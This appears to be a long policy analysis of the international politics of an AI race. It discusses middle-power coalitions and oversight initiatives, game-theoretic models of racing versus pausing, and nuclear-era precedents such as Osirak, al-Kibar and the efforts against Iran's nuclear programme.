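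Withholding equipment also takes time to work. A chip factory that cannot buy new machines will expand more slowly, but existing data centres will keep running. The threat of withholding equipment could influence a leading state planning its next five years of investment, but it would probably not stop one that thought it was six months from superintelligence. Middle powers therefore have more leverage now than they would near the end of a race, although most of them would find drastic measures easier to justify later.

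### A coalition that presses the leaders

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, with first signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. It calls for mandatory testing before companies deploy advanced models, shared reporting of serious incidents, and consideration of an international institution that could verify standards and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause.

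The call has no legal force and sets no thresholds, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it, then the San Francisco Declaration two months later, so states evidently think they can press the leading states while tying themselves more closely to one of them. That may be prudent, but it makes it harder to believe they would ever punish the United States for ignoring them.

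France has since organised its own appeal, the Paris Call. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), companies that joined in November agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, but the French announcement specified no timetable or penalties. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports President Macron's view that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in which middle powers would open their combined markets only to companies that passed safety tests and independent audits.

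This is probably the most practical form of pressure. AI companies want foreign customers, and testing costs them far less than abandoning superintelligence would. But a company could pass every test on the products it sold abroad while developing something much more dangerous to use itself or supply to its government. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group quoted in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, whereas governments could hold developers liable now under existing laws.

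*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* has a much harsher companion proposal, a binding agreement among middle powers to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. It would take effect once its members represented at least a fifth of the world's output and a fifth of its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of their AI services. A country that continued dangerous research would face sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Force would be a last resort in extreme cases. Members would agree on the penalties in advance and impose them together, so that no single country bore all the retaliation. An outsider could escape the penalties by joining a system of checks like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

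The membership threshold of a fifth of the world's population, more than 1.6 billion people, is hard to meet. The EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia together have fewer than half that many. The coalition would need India or several other populous countries, and India has just signed an AI supply-chain agreement with Washington.

A coalition of that size could impose noticeable costs on a leading state, but that state might accept them. Suppose sanctions cost it 5 per cent of its national income for three years, or 15 per cent of one year's income in total. If it saw a one in ten chance that superintelligence would permanently double its income, the expected gain would be 10 per cent a year, enough to cover the loss in eighteen months. A government that also expected a decisive advantage would accept much larger losses. The same sanctions might persuade a government to stop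 if it doubted it could control superintelligence, because it would expect to gain less by continuing.

The leader could also break up the coalition by offering one member better access to AI or threatening another's security. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the members together, but they would make countries more reluctant to join. The plan's supporters hope that once the coalition is large enough, the pressure will reverse, because either great power could isolate the other by joining and neither would want to be left outside. This is plausible for a coalition that includes most of the world's large economies, but it does not explain how the first members would survive until then.

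MIRI argues that an agreement can succeed without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition that includes the United States fits that condition much better than one of middle powers alone.

### Giving more states the power to intervene

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM would share the power to stop a dangerous project among many countries. An international body would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few monitored sites and develop safe systems there for its members. If about 30 per cent of the members agreed, they could shut down a dangerous project with remote off-switches. In extreme cases, states with suitable weapons could also attack a site on their own, so the sites would be in remote places.

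European countries would try to bring this about before the leading states agreed to it. France and Britain would strengthen their nuclear forces and warn that certain developments, such as automating much AI research outside a cooperative framework, might lead them to intervene. As under MAIM, they would escalate in steps, here from trade restrictions to missile strikes.

The off-switches would give smaller countries influence, and the voting rule would stop a nervous government from using them alone. The separate right to attack has no such safeguard. If five states could act independently and each had a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken attack that year would be nearly 10 per cent.

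The leaders would also have to accept the off-switches, since most of the chips are in their territory. Until they did, the strategy would rest on European threats against a much stronger ally. France might well frighten Washington into negotiating, but it could also lose American protection while Russia remained a danger. The strategy is more convincing as a design for an agreement the leaders already want than as a way to force them into one.

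### Preparing for the outcome

A government that doubts it can change the race can still prepare for the result. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Britain plans to improve its cyber defences and is considering a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. In November Britain and Norway agreed to explore cooperation on secure computing, military AI and testing advanced models, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway will also make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

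Such preparations help against criminals and hostile states as well as faulty AI. But they have the same limits for a middle power as resilience has for a great power, so a government that relied on them alone would have to hope that those leading AI development were careful.

A country can also try to share in the wealth if AI stays under control. Forethought notes that AI needs factories, skilled people and trusted businesses to create economic value, and most of these are outside the United States. Countries that have them might keep a good part of the gains, particularly if several AI companies competed to sell to them. They could also buy large stakes in those companies, which would pay off only if the leading country respected foreign property.

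## What game-theoretic models show

A government deciding whether to hold back in an AI race has to guess what its rival will do, while the rival makes the same guess about it. Game theorists study such choices by specifying what each player can do and how much it values each outcome. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Most models of an AI race have two players, the leader and a close rival, so they are of little use to a middle power. They are also poor at predicting whether states will race, because nobody can measure how much each state values each outcome. They are more useful for showing what governments would have to believe for holding back to make sense.

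### Rivalry, numbers and knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work draws on. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

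A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If *n* teams are equally careful, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also runs an extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

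The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and three others.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a higher *µ*, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

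Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows how capable any team is, since a team that knows a rival is just behind has the most to gain from skimping on safety. They suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects, which would reduce enmity and the number of competitors.

Racing looks especially attractive in this model because a disaster is no worse than losing, even at maximum enmity. Few people who worry about human extinction would accept that assumption, and several later models drop it.

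### When openness helps

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, and the first state's chance of winning is

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. If *m* is 20, it wins about 88 per cent of the time.

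More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. If two states can see each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information is safer than private information when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

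This qualifies Kreps's argument that rivals should be able to observe each other's progress. Her advice is sound if a small lead brings a small advantage. But if a few months' lead could decide the outcome, telling two nearly equal rivals how close they are might make both reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Space Race, in which the United States hurried its satellite programme after Sputnik showed how far the Soviet Union had got. A single example is weak support, though, and *m* is very hard to estimate before a race is over.

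They also consider cases where the loser's precautions matter too, for instance because both states run dangerous tests during the race. Each state then leaves some of the safety work to the other. If the two contribute equally to overall safety and enmity is 0.9, their formula for states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's gives a safety level up to 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered. This is worrying for superintelligence because a state that loses the race might finish its own system anyway.

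### The two dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A promise to cooperate in this game is worthless without a penalty for breaking it, because even a state that fully trusts its rival would cheat. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to match the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The problem is to convince each side that the other will keep its word.

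Katzke and Futerman print these payoffs for their trust dilemma:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| State defects | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

By convention, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row. Read that way, the state gets 10 instead of 0 by cooperating with a cooperative rival, and 2 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector, so it should always cooperate and faces no dilemma. The accompanying text describes a trust dilemma, so the two unequal pairs are probably in the wrong cells. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives the standard version of the game under its other name, stag hunt, and in that version the lone cooperator gets the lowest payoff.

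With the pairs swapped, a state that cooperates alone gets 0 and one that defects alone gets 2. If the state thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *q*, its average payoff is 10*q* from cooperating and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, so the state needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

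The threshold is low because the penalty for misplaced trust is mild. A state that holds back alone gets 0, only one point less than it would get in a race. Yet Katzke and Futerman also assume that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If that outcome were worth −50 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the state would need to be 86 per cent sure that its rival would also hold back.

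Some could argue that a race is nearly as bad as holding back alone, since it might end in war or extinction. If a race were worth −45, the required confidence would fall to 38 per cent. So two governments could agree that they were in a trust dilemma and still disagree about how strict inspections should be. To settle that, they would have to agree on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race.

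### Acceleration with a shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the same race can take either form. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

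Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16, so mutual restraint is stable only if both countries put the danger, *c*, above 16.

Even then, each country will accelerate if it expects the other to. The model makes the strong assumption that one rushed project is as dangerous as two, so a country that stays at the normal pace while its rival rushes loses ground without making anyone safer. If two rushed projects were more dangerous than one, a country could reduce the danger by holding back alone, and it might sometimes be right to do so.

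AGI will probably take years to develop, so Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version in which it may arrive in any round. Suppose the danger is now only 10, which makes the one-off game a prisoner's dilemma. In each round before AGI arrives, a country earns 10 from ordinary progress if both keep to the normal pace, 8 if both accelerate, 12 if it accelerates alone and 6 if only the other accelerates. If the countries had to choose a pace once and stick to it, both would accelerate.

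Suppose two countries each promise to keep to the normal pace until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, keeping the promise is worth about 23 points more than breaking it. If the chance is 70 per cent, breaking it is worth about 1.5 points more. The threat of punishment therefore works only while both countries expect AGI to be a long way off. If this is right, governments should try to agree on limits early, even though a distant danger is harder to take seriously. They also need to be able to detect violations in order to punish them.

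In Philip Root's model for RAND, by contrast, each side can sabotage the other, and repeated play makes the rivalry worse. So do the possibility of preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. Repetition may not help here because the fear of later punishment cannot restrain a state that expects to disarm its rival first. Root finds more room for cooperation when he adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

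### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not undergone peer review, asks how much worse than defeat a catastrophe must be before two self-interested states would pause. Each state either races or pauses, and five quantities determine the result:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, with 0 meaning that the rivals are equal
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
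- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- *σ* is the amount of uncertainty about who will win
- *s* is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races

A safety level of 0.85 means a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins, a figure that comes from expert surveys. A state's expected payoff is

*P*(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

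where *r* is the rival's safety level. The first bracket covers a victory, which is either safe and worth 1 or catastrophic and worth −*C*. The second covers a defeat, which leaves the state with 1 − *W* if the rival's system is safe.

If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)). A state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds by an amount that depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. With *σ* = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, and racing while an equal rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

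When two equal rivals both pause and *W* = 1, so that a safe defeat is worth nothing, each gets 0.5 on average. A state that breaks the pause gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). These payoffs are equal when *C* is about 1.6, and above that value neither state gains by breaking the pause.

The general formulas use *L*, the state's chance of losing when both sides choose the same policy. A state will join a pause that its rival is keeping if

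*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *L* − 1,

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *L* − 1.

The next table gives the resulting thresholds for *C*, calculated from these formulas with *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.85.

| | Equal rivals | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard does | 1.6 | any *C* |
| Leader pauses whatever the laggard does | 8.9 | 1.4 |
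| Laggard pauses if the leader does | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard pauses whatever the leader does | 8.9 | 16.4 |

The paper divides the possibilities into four "worlds". Equal rivals are in Preemption when *C* is below 1.6, and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one rival is ahead. If the gap is 0.2 and *C* is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard races.

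The leader has some reason to show restraint in Subversion. By the same formulas, it still wins 62 per cent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent in a mutual race to about 6 per cent. But a government that had promised its voters an agreement would probably not be satisfied with this outcome.

A smaller gap can be worse because it can lead both sides to race. With *C* still at 2 and a gap of 0.1, the laggard races because it has less to lose, and the leader races because it fears being overtaken. Exactly equal rivals with the same fears could have kept a mutual pause. The two relevant thresholds cross *C* = 2 at gaps of about 0.03 and 0.17, so a trust dilemma requires rivals that are almost level. If this carries over to the real world, the American lead is an obstacle to a mutual pause, and China might want something in return for accepting one.

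Hostility also affects whether a laggard holds back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an older model of risky technologies, a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows the same behaviour. With a gap of 0.2 and *C* = 2, the laggard joins the pause once *W* falls below about 0.66.

When *W* is 1, a *C* of zero makes catastrophe as bad as total defeat, and *C* > 1.6 means that the step from defeat to catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as large as the step from victory to defeat. People will find that condition easy to accept if they think extinction is far worse than Chinese or American domination, but not if they think the two are about equally bad. *Racing to the Precipice* in effect fixes *C* at zero, which partly explains why its teams are so reckless.

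A pause also holds only if both governments are worried. Suppose one of two equal rivals sets *C* at 3 and the other sets it at 1. The second will break any pause, and the first, expecting this, will race too. In this model, persuading Washington alone would then achieve nothing.

More uncertainty, represented by *σ*, makes a pause easier. If *σ* doubles to 0.2, the two thresholds for equal rivals drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but its formulas always produce a winner, so *σ* actually measures how much luck decides the race. Its inverse, 1/*σ*, has the same role as *m* in the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues. The result therefore does not show that doubts about whether superintelligence can be built would make states hold back, though such doubts may well do so for other reasons.

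### What happens when both hold back

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses an unusual model of a pause, in which there is no risk but one side still ends up with a safe superintelligence. This is closer to two careful projects than to a moratorium, under which nobody would build superintelligence.

A simpler calculation fits a moratorium more closely. The present situation is valued at 0, building a controlled superintelligence first is a gain of *G*, and losing control is a loss of *H*. If the rival holds back, a state that builds anyway expects (1 − *p*)*G* − *pH*, where *p* is the chance of losing control. It should hold back too if *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *H*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the loss is as large as the gain, and 10 per cent if the loss is nine times as large.

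This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be for the state, because nobody loses if both hold back. Losing matters only if the rival builds. The state should then build too, since the risk of catastrophe is much the same either way and it might at least win. The situation is therefore a prisoner's dilemma at low values of *p* and a trust dilemma at higher ones. If a leader puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, they must think extinction is less than nine times as bad as winning is good.

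The fear of losing plays a larger role in Abraham and colleagues' model because someone always reaches AGI, and the countries can choose only how dangerously it happens. Even when both countries are cautious, each has a 50% chance of coming second and can improve its odds by accelerating. A country that fears losing will therefore find a slower race harder to accept than a complete halt that it believes will last.

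*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic than any of these. It treats the shared cost of a catastrophe as something that cancels out when each side compares its options, which leaves the fear of coming second to decide the matter. A cost cancels out if it is the same whatever the state does. That is plausible for a state convinced that its rival will race regardless and that its own project adds no further danger. It is false if the state's own restraint would make a catastrophe less likely, as it does in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

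Much of the disagreement about which dilemma states face is over how much one state's restraint would reduce the danger from a rival. This is a factual question, but the game-theoretic models assume an answer to it. Because Chinese companies learn from American AI models, American restraint would probably reduce the danger from China but not remove it.

### Pausing and resuming

In all these models except the repeated ones, each side chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two players speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. They wrote the paper after Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. The players are companies that care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

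Each company's capabilities can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In the middle range both are possible, much as in a trust dilemma. Suppose that two equal companies are at the edge of safety, that joint racing would increase each one's profits by 20 per cent a year, that safety advances half as fast as capabilities do in a race, and that the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Under Fudenberg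 and Koh's payoffs, the companies would then earn more by pacing together than by racing together if the risk exceeds 10 per cent a year. Faster safety research lowers that threshold because pacing then means less delay, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

A pause can also come too late. If capabilities are already beyond what safety methods can handle, stopping leaves the dangerous systems in existence. Suppose capabilities are ahead of safety by the amount they advance in six months of racing, and safety advances half as fast. Safety then needs a year to catch up, and with a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of disaster during that pause is about 9.5 per cent. In the pacing equilibrium, equal rivals pause when their capabilities are slightly ahead of safety but race when they are too far ahead. Rivals that would both accept a moratorium today may therefore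 both reject it later, even if their fear of disaster has not lessened.

A leader that paces moves a chosen distance ahead of safety, then waits until either safety or its rival catches up, rather than trying to preserve its lead. If an American government paced because it hoped to use its lead to be cautious, it would be planning for China to catch up, so China's progress alone would not be a reason to start racing again.

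Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so cheating is more tempting. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' apparently opposite finding about knowledge, because teams use knowledge differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make one irrevocable choice, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's they can see a rival speed up and respond. An agreement should therefore focus on revealing whether each state is keeping to the agreed pace, more than on exactly how good its best system is, although inspectors may find it difficult to learn one without the other.

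### Courses the models leave out

In most of these models, states can only race or hold back. Root's includes sabotage, but the others leave out blocking, so they cannot show whether it is better or worse than building. Adding blocking to the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests how much this could matter. If the rivals are again equal, with *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and *C* = 0, so that neither thinks a catastrophe worse than defeat, each would break a mutual pause when blocking is impossible. But if a state that breaks the pause has more than about a 28 per cent chance of having its project wrecked, in which case the other side wins safely, neither gains by cheating.

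This calculation supports enforcing an agreement with the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. It offers less support for sabotage without an agreement, since it assumes that the blocker is pausing too. It also leaves out the risk of war, the main objection to sabotage. A model that included war would have to let the attacked state retaliate, and would need an estimate of how often limited attacks stay limited.

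The models also treat the winner's advantage as fixed by the technology, but states can change it. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would make losing the race less damaging. If it reduced *W* from 1 to 0.5, the value of *C* at which equal rivals could sustain a pause would fall from 1.6 to about 0.3. Resilience might therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even though dispersed data centres would make compliance harder to verify. The net effect isn't obvious, so a formal model that included both effects would be useful.

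Domestic politics is harder to add to these models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that a ruling party plays its own game to stay in power, facing a presidential election every four years in the American case. A party that expects to lose the next election may care very little about punishments that would come after it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the less a company values the future, the more it favours racing, and the same is probably true of governments. Leaders might therefore have good reasons to race even when holding back would be better for their country.

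## Historical cases of states facing a rival's new weapon

States' past responses to a rival's new weapon are the best evidence of how frightened leaders behave. Most cases involve nuclear weapons, though biological weapons resemble AI more closely in some ways.

### Building: the Manhattan Project

The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the danger in an August 1939 letter. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. The Manhattan Project began in 1942, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. But Germany never came close to building a bomb. By 1942 its army had concluded that one would come too late to affect the war, and its scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

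Allied investigators learned in late 1944, largely from papers captured in Strasbourg, that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because he no longer saw a reason for it, but hardly anyone else left. The United States tested its first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered, then used two on Japan, which had no prospect of building one. A government that builds superintelligence out of fear of a rival should not assume that its project will stop if the fear proves mistaken.

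Stalin already had a small nuclear programme, and after Hiroshima he made it a priority. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy. Only weeks earlier the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The United States tried to regain its lead with a hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952, but the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon three years later.

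The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than one might expect. It did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948, when the Americans had only about fifty bombs. This counts against premise 2, that the first holder of superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, but does not refute it, because fifty bombs carried by propeller aircraft were much weaker than the superintelligence Aschenbrenner has in mind, and American leaders chose not to attack while they held the monopoly.

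### Attacks considered and rejected

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many atomic bombs. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson for similar remarks.

That spring, President Truman's advisers had already rejected the idea in NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. They thought bombing alone would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning Europe, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Eisenhower formally ruled out preventive war in 1954. The two countries never fought a nuclear war, but restraint was still risky, because they came close to one in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

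A decade later the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), Burr and Richelson use declassified documents to show that the government took the idea seriously. President Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. One official remembered him wondering whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear sites. Kennedy raised the problem with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1961 and later sought joint action, but the Soviets refused. His officials drew up plans for air attacks and considered a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

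Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was less alarmed. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China while China could not reach the United States. He expected China's leaders to remain cautious. The following April he compared four ways of attacking:

- an American air attack would need too many sorties to destroy the targets completely
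- Taiwan could not mount an air attack alone, and the United States could not hide its help
- a ground attack by agents inside China was impossible because there were no suitable agents
- a team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could do great damage but not destroy a whole facility

Johnson thought an attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the Americans might not have found all the targets.

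Johnson was right to worry about the intelligence. The uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced bomb-grade uranium three months before he completed his study, but he thought the plant might never be finished, and American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, although the CIA had predicted in August that it would not do so until after the end of the year.

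By then President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. He accepted the Chinese bomb and tried to slow further progress with trade controls. According to Burr and Richelson, the officials who expected China to be cautious proved far more accurate than Kennedy. But Robert Johnson's case for restraint assumed that the bomb would not change the balance of power much, so an adviser who thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could not make the same case.

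### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

Israel has been more willing to attack. In 1979 its agents damaged the cores for Iraq's Osirak reactor at a French factory. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust.

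In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter argues that Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor did little to delay Iraq's nuclear program and may have helped it. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA estimated that the reactor could make 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Iraq would therefore have needed five years to collect enough for one bomb by the CIA's estimate, and less than eight months by Israel's.

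All these figures assume that nobody intervened. Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times to make enough plutonium for one weapon. Reiter thinks that the French technicians working at the site or international inspectors would have noticed, and that France would then have stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly to hide what it was doing. It still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991, but one former inspector estimated that without the war it could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

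Amos Yadlin defends Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq in *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS. He argues that both Iraq and Syria, which Israel attacked in 2007, lost far more time than technical estimates suggested, because later events diverted their leaders and resources. Yadlin flew in the first raid and headed military intelligence during the second, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. His argument also credits the Iraq raid for good luck, since Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait and provoke a war that wrecked his secret programme.

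A middle position fits the evidence best. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses newer Iraqi sources to argue that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that an attack can succeed as a military operation and still make the attacker less secure in the long run. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this danger the "preventive war paradox".

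The Syrian raid was a clearer success. North Korea was helping Syria secretly build a reactor in the desert at al-Kibar. Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, and when he declined, Israel destroyed it in September 2007. War was a serious possibility because Syria had missiles, chemical weapons and a border with Israel, so Israel kept quiet about the raid. INSS says this allowed President Assad to deny the attack and gave him a reason not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site and never rebuilt the reactor. The program had depended on one building and a foreign supplier, and a civil war began four years later.

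### Sabotage and war in Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so Iran is an important test of MAIM. Those efforts have included sabotage, sanctions, an agreement and two wars.

By most accounts, the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within about a year. The worm also spread to computers around the world, which is how security researchers discovered it.

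A 2015 agreement did more to limit the programme. Iran accepted inspections and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent (a bomb needs about 90 per cent) in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually broke the limits. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

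In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States then bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, but afterwards Iran kept them out of the damaged ones. In February 2026 the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

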